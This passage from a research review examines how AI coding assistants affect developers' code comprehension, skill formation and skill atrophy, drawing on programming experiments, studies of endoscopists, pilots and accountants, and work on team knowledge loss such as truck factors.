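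Every student worked without Copilot first so that the researchers could see how they programmed before any AI had influenced them. The researchers alternated which feature came first. But by the time the students turned Copilot on, they had already spent half an hour in the same codebase and taken a test on it. That practice may have raised their later scores and hidden some harm from Copilot, though fatigue could have had the opposite effect. Practice may also explain some of the gain in speed.

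The students had also just seen what a comprehension test looked like and could guess that another would follow. In the offloading experiments by Grinschgl et al., relying on a tool barely lowered the scores of people who knew beforehand that their memory would be tested. Oertel et al. and Balepur et al. didn't tell participants about their tests beforehand, which may be one reason they found larger differences.

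The lack of a detectable difference also doesn't mean that comprehension stayed the same. Qiao and colleagues report a *p*-value of 0.59. If Copilot had no effect at all, about 59 percent of such studies would still find a difference at least this large. If we assume a correlation of 0.5 between students' two scores, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from a loss of about 2.3 points to a gain of about 1.1 on the 15-point test. A loss of 2.3 points is about 15 percentage points, almost as large as the gap between agent and chatbot users in the game experiment. With 15 participants, the researchers could not have ruled out a loss that large, and they acknowledge that the small sample limited the study's statistical power.

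*Grasping AI Reliance in Program Comprehension and Coding* (Alakmeh, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) used the largest codebase of the four experiments, an online shop with 234 front-end files and 13 server files. The researchers asked 21 students to add a registration feature for new customers, which required changing at least five files. Eleven could use ChatGPT, and ten could only search the web. All 21 then had to add a similar login feature without help. After each task, they sketched how the relevant parts of the system fit together and answered multiple-choice questions about it.

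Six of the 11 students with ChatGPT completed the registration task, as did four of the ten without it. Their comprehension scores after the task were almost the same, averaging 0.59 with ChatGPT and 0.62 without it on a scale from 0 to 1. Only three students completed the login task, one with ChatGPT and two without. The spread of the scores implies a confidence interval for the difference in comprehension from roughly 0.25 lower with ChatGPT to 0.20 higher, so the study cannot rule out a large effect in either direction.

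### Why the results differ

The differences all point the same way, and the four results contradict one another less than their headlines suggest.

| Experiment | Participants | Assistant | Comparison | Code in the test | Score with the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oertel and colleagues | 35, in all conditions | Chat | Writing by hand | Own one-method programs | 8.5 points lower |
| Balepur and colleagues | 54, in two groups | Agent | Restricted chatbot | Own web game | About 17 points lower |
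| Qiao and colleagues | 15, in both conditions | Copilot | No Copilot, always first | Existing application, about 3,800 lines | 4 points lower, not significant |
| Alakmeh and colleagues | 21, in two groups | ChatGPT | Web search | Existing application, 247 files | 3 points lower, not significant |

Small samples alone may explain the different results, since both inconclusive studies are compatible with a loss as large as the one Oertel and colleagues found. But the experiments also differ in ways that should affect their results.

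An assistant's effect on understanding may depend partly on whose code the test covers. People who write a program by hand learn how it works, and they can miss some of that knowledge when an assistant writes it for them. In an existing codebase, neither group wrote most of the code. Qiao and colleagues, for example, asked students what the functions in an existing file did and what would happen if someone removed one block of it. The students had to learn this by reading, with or without Copilot. Without Copilot, their code passed only a third of the tests on average, so they hadn't written much working code either. An assistant can hardly reduce people's knowledge of code that they wouldn't have written or studied anyway.

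The comparison group also matters. Balepur and colleagues compared agent users with people who had to write their own program, so their study could capture the full effect of writing code. Alakmeh and colleagues compared ChatGPT users with ten people who could search the web, six of whom never finished the task. People who get stuck may learn a lot about the part where they are stuck but little about the rest of the system. An assistant could help them get past that part and see more of the system.

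Agents probably also leave people with less understanding than chats do. Oertel's participants had to describe the problem to the chat, copy the code into their program and deal with its errors, whereas an agent user in the game experiment could type a request and click "Accept All". The gap in understanding was larger in the game experiment, which fits this explanation. However, recognition questions that favored people who had typed their code widened that gap, and none of the four teams compared an agent with an unrestricted chat on the same task.

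The effect of task size is harder to judge. Three of Oertel's participants saw little or no difference in their understanding of such short programs, but expected a difference in larger ones. That is plausible, because nobody can quickly reread a program of 50,000 lines. But no developer knows most of a program that size in detail, so the understanding she loses by delegating one change may be a smaller part of what she needs to know. The four experiments can't show which effect is stronger, because they differ in many ways besides task size.

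### How people used the assistant

In each experiment, people with the same assistant varied widely in how much they understood. Those who handed over more of the work generally understood less.

In the game experiment, 79 percent of the prompts to the agent were copied from the list of requirements with little change. Students who used such prompts averaged 65 percent on the comprehension questions. Nine students sometimps put the requirements into technical terms, for example by naming the part of the page where a message should appear, and they averaged 74 percent. Scores varied more with how students reviewed the agent's changes. Seven students accepted changes one file at a time and averaged 78 percent, which was still below the average for chatbot users. Six sometimes sent the next request without reviewing the last change, which automatically accepted it, and they averaged 62 percent.

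Oertel and colleagues found a similar pattern with their chat. Participants found faults more slowly if more of their final code came from the chat or if they had pasted more of the task description into their prompts, and those who did both were slower still. Participants didn't spend the time they saved on extra checking. They ran their programs and tests about as often as they did for handwritten code, and ten said they checked the generated code only superficially.

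Reading what the assistant writes doesn't seem to be enough to understand the code. In the study by Qiao and colleagues, the seven students with the lowest comprehension scores spent 24 percent of their session looking at Copilot's responses, while the other eight spent 8 percent. The students who understood more inspected their code more often and spent twice as much of their time writing it.

People chose their own way of working in all these comparisons, which weakens them. In the game experiment, the students who accepted changes file by file had scored 71 percent on the web programming quiz, against 60 percent for those who let changes through automatically, so skill may explain both the careful review and the understanding. The pattern remained when Balepur and colleagues adjusted for quiz scores, but they call these results exploratory. To find out whether careful review protects understanding,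 researchers would have to assign people to it at random.

Alakmeh and colleagues sorted the 21 students in their study into three types. "Self-sufficient" students could understand the system, plan a change and carry it out on their own. "Understanding-gated" students understood the system and planned the change themselves but relied on AI for the coding. "AI-steered" students let AI lead the whole process.

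| Type | Students | Average comprehension | Completed the registration task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-sufficient | 3 | 0.73 | 3 |
| Understanding-gated | 10 | 0.76 | 3 |
| AI-steered | 8 | 0.36 | 4 |

The study by Tavantzis and colleagues does not support the conclusion that letting AI lead cuts understanding in half, though they come close to saying so when they write that AI-steered participants showed "significantly lower ability to explain and transfer their knowledge". They sorted the students into types using case files that already contained the comprehension results. A student who drew a good sketch of the system counted as a "strong cartographer", which was one of the signs of a self-sufficient or understanding-gated student. The types were therefore bound to differ somewhat in comprehension, whatever the effect of AI.

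Three of the eight AI-steered students also had no AI during the registration task. The researchers classed them as AI-steered based on how they struggled without it and what they said about depending on it. Their low scores can't result from delegating that task, though they may reflect earlier habits or limited experience. The paper describes the types without making a causal claim, and it names prior expertise as a major factor in how much people rely on AI.

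The types do show that completing a task and understanding it can be very different things. Four of the five AI-steered students who had ChatGPT completed the registration task, mostly by pasting in what it gave them. The understanding-gated students knew the system about twice as well, but seven of the ten did not complete it. Some lost time checking and debugging ChatGPT's suggestions, and others knew what to change but not how to write it in this programming environment. No student of either type completed the login task, so understanding the system was not enough to do the next job unaided.

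### Whether people notice what they don't understand

Failing to understand a piece of code is more dangerous when a developer thinks she understands it, because she has less reason to reread it before changing it. Storey expects this false confidence to be common. She cites research by Shaw and Nave on "cognitive surrender", their term for adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny. They found that it raises people's confidence even when the AI is wrong.

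The programming experiments are more reassuring about individuals. In the game experiment, agent users reported weaker understanding than chatbot users, and across both groups, students who said they understood their code tended to score higher. In the registration study, the AI-steered students rated their confidence in making a similar change at 1.9 out of 5, the lowest of the three types of student. In the fault-finding experiment, people who rated their understanding one point higher on a five-point scale took about 20 percent less time per fault.

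But this awareness was imprecise. Of the 33 people who rated both their handwritten and their chat-written program in the fault-finding experiment, 18 gave them the same rating, 12 rated the handwritten one higher and 3 the chat-written one. In interviews afterwards, all of them agreed they generally understand generated code less well than their own. Some seem to have known this in general but not applied it to the program they had just finished. One participant said human code was easier to understand and gave the unseen program as an example, but a language model had generated that program.

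Students in the game experiment preferred the agent even though they felt they understood less, and most of those who had used the restricted chatbot would have preferred an agent for new tasks. Several participants in the fault-finding experiment chose more deliberately when to use AI. Eleven said they were more comfortable delegating tasks that were simple, unimportant or easy to check, and seven avoided AI for hobby projects or when they wanted to learn something new.

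### What the four experiments leave open

Most of the participants were students. Oertel and colleagues included some professional developers, but too few to say how professionals differ. Professionals know more patterns and may understand generated code faster. They may also read it more carefully because they expect to answer for it later, or they may be under more pressure to move on to the next task. In the fault-finding experiment, each additional year of professional experience was associated with about 5 percent more time per fault, after adjusting for coding skill. That may well be a coincidence in a sample this small and mixed, but it doesn't support the idea that experience protects people.

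The assistants were also weaker than those available by late 2026. Participants in Oertel and colleagues' study worked with Qwen3-32B, while the team used Claude Opus 5.5, a far stronger model, to help build the study's software. A better model makes fewer mistakes for developers to find and fix, so they may learn less about the code. But Oertel and colleagues note that it might also write code closer to what developers expect, making it easier to understand.

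None of the participants worked on a system they already knew. A developer who has maintained a billing system for five years can relate an agent's change to the rest of the system, and she may see at once that it will charge the wrong customers. The students in these experiments had at most a couple of hours to learn the code, and their tasks came with clear requirements. The tests covered what the code did but very little about why it was built that way, which is the hardest part of a system for maintainers to work out from the files.

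Participants also did the extension and login tasks without the agent or chat. The results show what people can do alone, for instance during an outage or when a model keeps failing. Maintainers can normally ask an agent to make the next change too, and an experiment on that situation would have to measure whether people who understand the code get better changes from the agent or catch more of its mistakes.

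Finally, everyone took the test within hours of writing the code, and usually within minutes. Maintainers often return to code after months. Much of the advantage in the fault-finding experiment came from remembering the code, so forgetting could have erased most of it by then. To find out, researchers would have to test the same people on the same programs six months later.

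## Do programming skills weaken when an assistant does the work?

A developer who has forgotten a program can learn it again if she still has the programming skill. Delegating work to an assistant could harm that skill in two ways. She may never acquire a skill because the assistant does the work she would have learned from, which is a failure of skill formation. Or she may lose a skill because she has stopped using it, which is skill atrophy. Researchers have run randomized experiments on skill formation in programming. They have little evidence on atrophy among programmers beyond self-reports, so most of the evidence on atrophy comes from other occupations.

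### Learning a new library

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 developers to learn Trio, a Python library. The research was part of a fellowship program at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. All the developers used Python every week and had tried AI assistants, but none had used Trio. More than half had been coding for at least seven years, although Anthropic calls the group mostly junior in its summary of the study.

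Trio is a tool for asynchronous programming, in which a program does other work while it waits for something slow, such as a database response. The developers had up to 35 minutes to write first a timer that printed every second while other functions ran, and then a function that fetched records and handled missing ones. Everyone had instructions, some starter code and web search. Half of them, chosen at random, also had a GPT-4o chat assistant that could see their code and write the full solution on request.

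Afterwards everyone took a 14-question quiz without AI. They had to find errors in Trio code, work out what a piece of code did and answer questions about the ideas behind the library. Developers who had used the assistant did clearly worse.

Shen and Tamkin report a 17 percent gap in quiz scores between the assistant group and the hand-coding group, and the safest reading is a gap of 15 to 17 percentage points. According to Anthropic, the assistant group averaged 50 percent and the hand-coding group 67 percent, so the 17 must be percentage points, since the relative difference is about a quarter. But the paper also puts the gap at 4.15 points out of 27, or 15.4 percentage points, and Anthropic's chart shows averages of about 50 and 65 percent.

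The effect size (Cohen's *d*) was 0.738, smaller than in the web game experiment. The estimate is rough because each group had only 26 people. The reported figures imply a 95 percent confidence interval of about 4 to 27 percentage points for the difference between the groups.

The assistant users saved little time in exchange. They took roughly 23 minutes on average, compared with 25 for the hand coders, a difference that could easily be chance (*p* = 0.39). All of the assistant users completed both tasks, though, while four hand coders ran out of time on the second. Some assistant users spent up to 11 minutes composing questions. In an earlier pilot with 20 people, the assistant had saved a good deal of time, but the hand coders had struggled with Python syntax unrelated to Trio, so the researchers added syntax hints before the main study.

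The hand coders also ran into more errors, with a median of three compared with one for the assistant users. Many of the hand coders' errors were specific to Trio. For example, if a developer forgets to mark certain calls with "await", Python warns her that the function never ran. To fix this, she has to learn something about how Trio handles waiting, which the quiz tested. The gap in scores was largest on the debugging questions and smallest on code reading. Shen and Tamkin think the hand coders learned to debug by running into errors and fixing them. That agrees with the research on troubleshooting, but they hadn't planned this comparison, and nobody assigned errors to people at random.

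### Six ways of using the assistant

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted 24 of the 26 assistant users by what they asked for.

| What the developers did | Developers | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the assistant write code, then asked questions until they understood it | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
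| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
| Had the assistant write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Began with a question or two, then handed over all the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Had the assistant check and fix their code again and again | 4 | 24% | 31 min |

The upper and lower halves of the table each contain twelve developers. Weighted by group size, the upper half averaged about 69 percent, slightly more than the people who had no assistant, and the lower half averaged about 33 percent. So the loss came from half of the assistant users, and the others seem to have lost nothing.

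The developers who had the assistant do their debugging took the longest and learned the least, which suggests that spending time on a task does little for learning if the assistant solves the hard part. Developers who typed out the assistant's code by hand scored about the same on the quiz as those who pasted it.

The table is a weak basis for advice because the groups are tiny and, as in the experiments on understanding, people chose their own way of working. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) summarizes better evidence that the kind of help matters, from a randomized experiment in high school mathematics. Access to a standard ChatGPT interface raised students' practice grades by 48 percent but lowered their grades on a later exam without AI by 17 percent. Students whose AI tutor gave hints also did better in practice, and their exam grades did not fall.

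### How far the Trio result reaches

Shen and Tamkin studied an early chat assistant. They expect coding agents to do more harm, since writing a question for the chat at least made people think about the task. This is a reasonable guess, but they did not test it.

The quiz also came minutes after the work. The gap might have closed within a month as people forgot Trio, or grown if learning more at the start made later lessons easier.

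Half an hour with a new library is also a poor approximation of a job. A developer who needs Trio at work will use it again the next day and has a reason to learn it, whereas these participants received a flat fee and instructions to work fast. However, they knew a quiz was coming. In the offloading experiments by Grinschgl and others, such a warning almost removed the harm. It did not here, possibly because people were hurrying.

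No direct replication seems to have appeared by the end of 2026. In the nearest later experiment, the web game study, Balepur and colleagues found that people who used an agent understood their own program less well, but this finding concerns knowledge of one program rather than a skill.

Yao's own research uses data from 2018 to 2025 on 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website where people practice on programming puzzles and compete for ratings. Yao couldn't see who used AI, so Yao looked for signs it would probably leave: more puzzles solved at the first attempt, fewer attempts per puzzle and fewer quick retries after a failure. After ChatGPT's release, typical users who showed this pattern one standard deviation more strongly gained about 18 fewer rating points, which is roughly 6 percent of the average gain.

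Among users who also entered two elite contests that ban AI and enforce the ban in person, however, Yao found no clear link between the pattern and slower progress. Among university contestants who had started in the AI era, those whose practice shifted further toward the pattern belonged to teams that scored somewhat higher, though this result fell just short of statistical significance. Yao's explanation is that the qualifying rounds, which also ban AI, keep out people who let it replace their practice and admit people who use it to practice better. Alternatively, the pattern may have little to do with AI. A user who chooses easier puzzles would also solve more of them at once, and the shift in practice did not line up neatly with the release of either GitHub Copilot or ChatGPT.

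Using AI can even improve how well people later work without it. According to a study that Yao cites, call center workers who had been using an AI assistant still handled chats faster during its outages than they had before they got it. In a three-month experiment with patent lawyers, senior lawyers who had worked with AI later did better without it than a control group. Junior lawyers did no better on average, but more of them did well and more did badly, which looks a lot like the split in the Trio study.

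### What is known about experienced programmers

To measure skill loss, researchers would have to test experienced developers without AI, let them delegate coding to an assistant for a year or two, and then test them again alongside a group that had kept coding by hand. Nobody appears to have done this. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), a paper on AI progress and human judgment, lists only industry usage data and self-reports as evidence on deskilling in software engineering.

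In *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), engineers said that when they worked with AI they broke problems into parts less often, used the debugger less and read less documentation. Skills can weaken from disuse only if people practice them less, but these self-reports don't show how fast the skills weaken, or whether they weaken at all.

Italy's temporary block on ChatGPT in the spring of 2023 was close to a test of whether relying on an assistant weakens programming skills. *Beyond Code* (2025) describes a study which found that losing ChatGPT made no significant difference to the quantity or quality of Italian developers' output overall, and that less experienced developers improved. But ChatGPT had been public for only about four months, and the study covered a short period, so developers had had little time to lose skills.

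### Endoscopists

The best-known evidence that using AI weakens skills comes from medicine. In a colonoscopy, an endoscopist examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Some clinics now use software that marks suspicious spots on the screen. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies performed without this software at four Polish centers, comparing the three months before the centers introduced it with the three months after. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, reports that the study covered 1,443 procedures by 19 experienced endoscopists. The endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of patients before the software was introduced and in 22.4 percent after.

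Developers who delegate all day have reason to worry if these doctors really lost a fifth of their detection rate within three months. That loss is uncertain because the patients before and after were not alike, and the study did not report how long the doctors spent looking. Two related measures, the number of adenomas per procedure and the detection of advanced growths, did not fall significantly. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* notes that this is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill.

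A newer trial found no loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI software. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters in 28.3 percent of patients before the period and 27.2 percent after it. The rate for the seven less experienced doctors rose from 31.9 percent to 39.5 percent with the software and was 36.3 percent afterward, but the apparent gain disappeared once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients.

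For the experienced doctors, the Norwegian results are compatible with anything from a 24 percent fall in the odds of finding a polyp to a 12 percent rise. In the Polish study, the estimated fall in the odds of finding an adenoma was 31 percent. The Norwegian results are therefore evidence against a loss that large, but they don't rule out a smaller one.

Neither result transfers easily to programming, because an endoscopist who uses the software still steers the camera and watches the same picture. A similar programming tool would highlight likely bugs while a developer wrote her own code. This kind of tool may even help people learn. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, a study of six trainees, that those who had learned with the software performed better in their later colonoscopies. A coding agent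 takes over much more of the work, so the Norwegian doctors' steady results are weak evidence that a developer who no longer writes code will keep her skills.

### Pilots

Airline pilots have worked with automation for much longer, and it does take over most of the task. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) put 16 Boeing 747 pilots, who averaged almost 18,000 flying hours, in a simulator and switched off one system after another.

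The pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft by hand reasonably well, even though only two of them ever practiced with both the autopilot and the flight director (a display that shows the pilot which way to steer) turned off. They had more trouble with the mental tasks. When they had to navigate by radio beacons instead of the flight computer, 15 of the 16 could still tune in a beacon, but they strayed from their assigned altitude in 5 of 32 cases, by an average of 4,686 feet. They also struggled to recognize instrument failures when the researchers secretly disabled the warnings.

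A 1971 experiment found the same division. Pilots who stopped flying for four months kept their hand-eye skills but lost much of their ability to recall procedures, keep track of their position and notice that something was wrong.

For programmers, the closest equivalent to a hand-eye skill is probably typing correct syntax. Tracing where a value comes from, or noticing that a result looks odd, is more like navigating without a map display. If programming skills fade the way flying skills do, developers would stay good at typing syntax, which they need least because assistants supply it, and get worse at tracing values and noticing odd results.

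The pilots' trouble with the thinking tasks was also linked to how much their minds wandered while the automation was on. Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots can keep these skills if they closely follow what the automation is doing. That would be encouraging for developers who read an agent's changes with care, but it rests on a correlation among 16 people tested only once. The researchers also had no record of how well the same pilots navigated twenty years earlier, so they couldn't measure how much skill the pilots had lost. Developers also have more time than pilots to recover when automation fails, and can usually spend an afternoon with the documentation.

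### Accountants

Accounting is closer to programming, since both are office work with documents and rules. Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion*, studied a firm whose software had automated the accounting of fixed assets, such as buildings and machines. When the firm stopped using the software, the accountants could not do the task, which caused major problems for clients, one of the researchers told Digital Nation.

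Rinta-Kahila and colleagues describe a vicious circle in which reliance on the software made both the staff and the organization complacent. People paid less attention to what the software was doing, did less to maintain their own skills and checked the results less carefully. As their skills declined, they became less able to notice the decline, and their managers didn't notice it either.

This is one case, and the researchers reconstructed it afterwards. Some of what the accountants lacked may have been knowledge of their clients' records rather than accounting skill. Still, a software team could get into the same position without noticing, because its output would look fine as long as the assistant worked. *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018), an earlier paper by the group, also covers how such workers recover, so the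 loss need not be permanent.

### The supervision problem

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the general problem in "Ironies of automation" (1983), a paper about industrial plants and aircraft. Engineers automate a task because people do it less reliably than a machine, but they still leave people to watch the machine and take over in situations its designers did not foresee. These are the hardest moments of the job, and the operator has had little chance to practice the skills they require. The better the automation, the less often she has to step in and the less prepared she will be. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automatic systems may need the greatest investment in training people.

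The 2009 crash of Air France flight 447 has become the standard example of skill loss under automation. Faulty speed readings led the automatic system to hand control to the crew, who stalled the aircraft over the Atlantic. *Collaborative Work with Highly Automated Marine Navigation Systems* recounts that investigators listed the lack of training in manual flying at high altitude among the contributing causes. The crash was therefore partly due to skills the pilots had never been taught, rather than skills they had lost.

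A developer who works with an agent has to supervise it in much the same way. She must notice when a change is wrong, then explain the problem to the agent or fix the code herself. This requires debugging, the skill in which the assistant users in the Trio experiment fell furthest behind.

Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its own engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them. Some were concerned that relying on AI could weaken the skills they need to supervise it, a problem the report calls the "paradox of supervision". One engineer worried more about being unable to use AI safely than about being unable to code alone. A security engineer described a proposal from Claude that was "really smart in the dangerous way", like the work of a talented junior, and said only someone with experience would have recognized it as a mistake. More than half of those surveyed said they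 could fully delegate no more than a fifth of their work, so most of what they did with Claude still needed their judgment.

They disagreed about whether they were losing that judgment. "I am for sure atrophying in my skills as a software engineer," one said, but added that those skills could come back and were no longer needed. Another had lost only minor abilities, such as making charts, and could still write critical code well. Someone else believed that exploring ideas faster had sped up their learning. Several had gained skills, such as engineers who had worked only on servers and databases and now built user interfaces.

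These engineers were early users with unusually good access to the tools, and they answered under their own names to their employer, which sells the tools. Claude has also improved a great deal since then, and the engineers were already changing which tasks they delegated. Their remarks are mainly useful for showing what skilled developers notice about themselves. Some felt no loss of skill, but that is weak evidence that there was none, because the accountants didn't notice their own loss.

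Developers could escape Bainbridge's trap if supervision is itself good practice. A developer who reads ten changes a day and finds the mistakes in them is exercising her skill, though a different part of it. She gets more practice the more closely she looks, but if the agent is nearly always right, she has few mistakes to find and little reason to look for them.

### Unable to work without AI, or unwilling?

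*Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors* (de Souza Santos, Santos and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes dependence, which means working a tool into one's routine because it is useful, from overreliance, which means trusting a tool beyond its abilities and no longer checking it. Most of the 119 software practitioners surveyed described dependence. Many turned to AI before documentation or colleagues but kept checking its output. The survey was exploratory, so it can't show how common either habit is among developers in general.

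Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, tested how people perform when they suddenly lose access to an AI assistant. The tasks were fractions and reading comprehension, not code. In one experiment, people worked through 12 fraction problems with or without an assistant that had the answers, then everyone did three more without it. People who had been given the assistant solved 57 percent of the last three problems, compared with 74 percent for the others. They also skipped 20 percent of those problems, compared with 11 percent for the others, which the researchers take as a sign that they gave up more easily.

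The researchers point out a flaw in that experiment. They excluded anyone who solved fewer than 3 of the first 12 problems, but people with an assistant could reach that threshold by asking it for the answers. The exclusions removed 43 people from the group without AI and only 6 from the group with it, so the weaker participants who remained were mostly in the AI group. When the researchers repeated the experiment with a pretest that nobody could use AI to pass, the gap in problems solved shrank from 17 percentage points to 6 (71 versus 77 percent). The difference in skipping, 10 versus 7 percent, was no longer statistically significant.

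The 61 percent of assistant users who simply asked for answers accounted for most of the remaining difference. They solved 65 percent of the final problems, compared with 76 percent for those who asked for hints. Again, participants had chosen how to use the assistant, although the groups had done about equally well on the pretest.

The result more likely reflects missed practice and motivation than lost skill, since people don't forget how to add fractions in a quarter of an hour. The people without AI had just practiced on a dozen similar problems, and the others had not. Participants' pay also did not depend on correct answers, so they lost no money by skipping problems. A developer whose assistant fails during an outage has stronger reasons to keep going.

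Experienced developers have turned down paid work because they were reluctant to go without AI. METR, a nonprofit research group, ran a randomized trial in early 2025 in which experienced open-source developers took 19 percent longer on tasks where they could use AI. *Using Biometrics to Understand AI-Assisted Coding Performance and its Perception* (2026) reports that they had expected AI to make them 24 percent faster and still believed afterwards that it had made them 20 percent faster. The slowdown result is out of date because the tools have changed so much, but the developers' misjudgment is still a reason for caution when developers report on their own skills.

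METR had trouble running a second trial, which it began in August 2025 with 57 developers. A growing share of developers did not want to do half of their work without AI, even for $50 an hour on tasks they chose. Of those who took part, 30 to 50 percent said they had held back some tasks to avoid the risk of having to do them without AI. One completed none of the tasks for which AI was not allowed. Another said that working without AI was "like trying to get across the city walking" after getting used to taking an Uber.

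METR (2026) estimated that developers from the original trial were now 18 percent faster with AI and new recruits were 4 percent faster, but neither figure was clearly different from zero. METR thinks the true gains are probably larger, because the people and tasks that benefit most from AI were missing from the data. The new trial also paid less than the first, which paid 150 dollars an hour, and this may have put people off.

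It is sensible for a developer to refuse to spend 20 hours on something an agent does in two, and the refusal doesn't show that the developer has forgotten how to do it. But METR's figures compare how long people take with AI and without it, so if developers had become slower at working alone, that would also appear as a gain from AI. The published results can't distinguish that slowdown from a real gain.

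### Skills that deserve to lapse

Most programmers today cannot write assembly language, the notation close to a processor's own instructions that early programmers used, and few people regret this. Compilers took over the job, and programmers used the time they saved to work on harder problems. Some of Anthropic's staff see AI assistants as the next step in the same direction, with English as the programming language. One of them objected to talk of "getting rusty" because the phrase implies that coding will someday go back to what it was. Another recalled that the earlier step caused most engineers to lose their deep understanding of how a computer's memory works.

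Developers also form new skills while working with assistants. In *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*, Vella and Blincoe (2026) surveyed professional engineers twice, six months apart, 95 of whom took part in both rounds. They propose the term "supervisory engineering work" for directing an assistant, judging its output and correcting it. If developers will spend their days doing this, these are the skills they should have.

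The comparison with assembly depends on how far people can trust the layer below them. A compiler translates exact instructions by fixed rules, and it is so rarely wrong that a Python programmer can spend her career without checking its output. An agent works from a request in ordinary language, which leaves many decisions open. As long as somebody has to check those decisions, reading and debugging code is not an obsolete skill. Penttinen argues in *Technology-induced erosion of skills* that people must let go of obsolete skills to benefit from automation, but that letting go does harm when they are still responsible for work they no longer understand. By that standard, a developer can safely forget how to write a sorting routine but still needs to know how to find out why an invoice is wrong, unless her employer is willing to leave that to the agent too.

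Atrophy may also be easier to fix than failed skill formation. People generally relearn a skill faster than they first learned it, so a developer with twenty years of debugging experience may recover most of her skill within weeks of needing it, while one who has delegated since her first job would be learning it for the first time. One senior engineer at Anthropic mostly used AI when they already knew what the answer should look like, which they had learned by doing software engineering "the hard way". The engineer thought that someone earlier in their career would need a lot of deliberate effort to keep improving instead of accepting whatever the model produced.

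## How does a team lose its shared understanding of a system?

A team can lose its understanding of a system even if every member's programming skill stays intact. Large systems have always been too complex for one person to understand fully, so developers divide the knowledge among themselves. In a billing team, for example, Ana may know how the program calculates tax and Ben how it exchanges data with the bank. Ana doesn't have to learn Ben's part as long as she knows to ask him before she changes anything that affects payments. Storey counts knowing who knows what as part of a team's understanding, because without it people stop finding the colleague who could help them.

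Tavantzis and colleagues note that a gap in one developer's knowledge does little harm until the work requires that knowledge and no colleague can supply it. The harm can also come long after the knowledge is lost. If Ben leaves, the bank connection will keep working, and the team may not need what he knew until the bank changes its file format a year later.

Some parts of a system may not need an expert. *What Will Remain Human in Software Architecture?* (van Heesch, Zimmermann and Kohls, 2026) reports a discussion among 22 software practitioners and academics. One participant saw no loss of responsibility in not knowing the inside of a component, provided it was well contained and its behavior could be measured from outside. A currency converter fits this description, since anyone can compare its results with published rates. It would be harder to check a late-fee exemption for customers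 whose numbers begin with 7, because an outsider wouldn't know what the right result is.

### How many people can leave

Long before AI assistants, researchers studied the risk that a team loses its shared understanding of a system when developers leave. Their usual measure is the truck factor, the smallest number of developers whose departure would put a project in serious trouble.

Avelino, Constantinou and colleagues (2019), in *On the abandonment and survival of open source projects*, estimated projects' truck factors from the records of who changed what. The truck factor is the smallest number of developers who together are main authors of at least half the files. Their method picks each file's main author or authors based on who created the file and how many changes each developer has made to it. Suppose a billing program has ten files with one main author each. Ana is the main author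 of four, Ben of three, and three colleagues of one each. Ana alone covers only 40 percent of the files, but she and Ben together cover 70 percent, so the truck factor is 2.

Among 1,932 popular open-source projects, 57 percent had a truck factor of 1 and 25 percent had a truck factor of 2. In 315 projects, or 16 percent, all the main developers had stopped contributing at some point. Most of these projects had depended on one person, but the Point Cloud Library, with more than 2,200 files, had six main developers, and all of them had left by June 2015.

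Of the 315 projects, 128 (41 percent) recovered, usually within a year and usually because one new developer took over. In about four in ten recoveries, everyone who took over had contributed nothing before the old developers left. These recoveries count against Naur's strict view that nobody can revive a program without the people who hold its theory. But the new developers who answered a survey most often said that friendly and active owners or members had helped them, so many did have someone to ask. The projects that recovered were also small, with a median of 54 files when their developers left.

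The other 187 projects may have failed for reasons other than a lack of understanding. Some may have been nearly finished, or users may have lost interest. The new developers named lack of time as their main obstacle, followed by difficulty getting permission to change the project's main copy. Hardly anyone complained about the code itself. However, the survey went only to people who had succeeded, so it missed anyone who gave up because they couldn't understand the code.

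Losing the main developers is much more common in less popular projects. In *Myth*, Nourry, Kondo and colleagues (2024) repeated the analysis on 36,464 projects and found that about 90 percent had lost all their main developers at least once. Only 27 percent of those projects found a new main developer. The surviving projects were younger than the others in the first study but older in the second. Both studies count a developer as gone after a year without a change, although Avelino and colleagues found that almost one in five main developers had returned after a longer break.

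These survival rates don't apply to companies, which can pay someone to take over, but companies still lose knowledge when people leave. *Factoring Expertise, Workload, and Turnover into Code Review Recommendation* (2023) cites earlier research linking turnover to more defects. *Balanced Knowledge Distribution among Software Development Teams* (2022) draws on interviews with 27 practitioners and managers at three companies. It reports that a temporary absence can do as much damage as a departure if an urgent problem comes up while the person is away, and that someone who leaves for good may still be available to answer questions.

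### Storey's three debts

A team can also lose its understanding even if nobody leaves. Storey saw this in an entrepreneurship course where student teams used AI to build products quickly. By week eight, one team could no longer make progress because simple changes broke things in unexpected places. The students blamed messy code. When Storey questioned them, nobody could explain why they had made some design decisions or how the parts of the system were supposed to work together, and they hadn't written any of it down.

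She gave more detail in an interview for LeadDev's *AI coding creates two kinds of debt. You’re only measuring one* (2026). On one team, a single student had supervised the AI that wrote the code, and the others could not follow the code. That student did not understand it well either, and said that every attempted change broke something else. The team had also lost track of which features it was building and why.

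Storey concluded that technical debt was only part of the problem, and she proposed a model with three kinds of debt.

| Debt | What is missing or faulty | Where it lies | What it makes harder |
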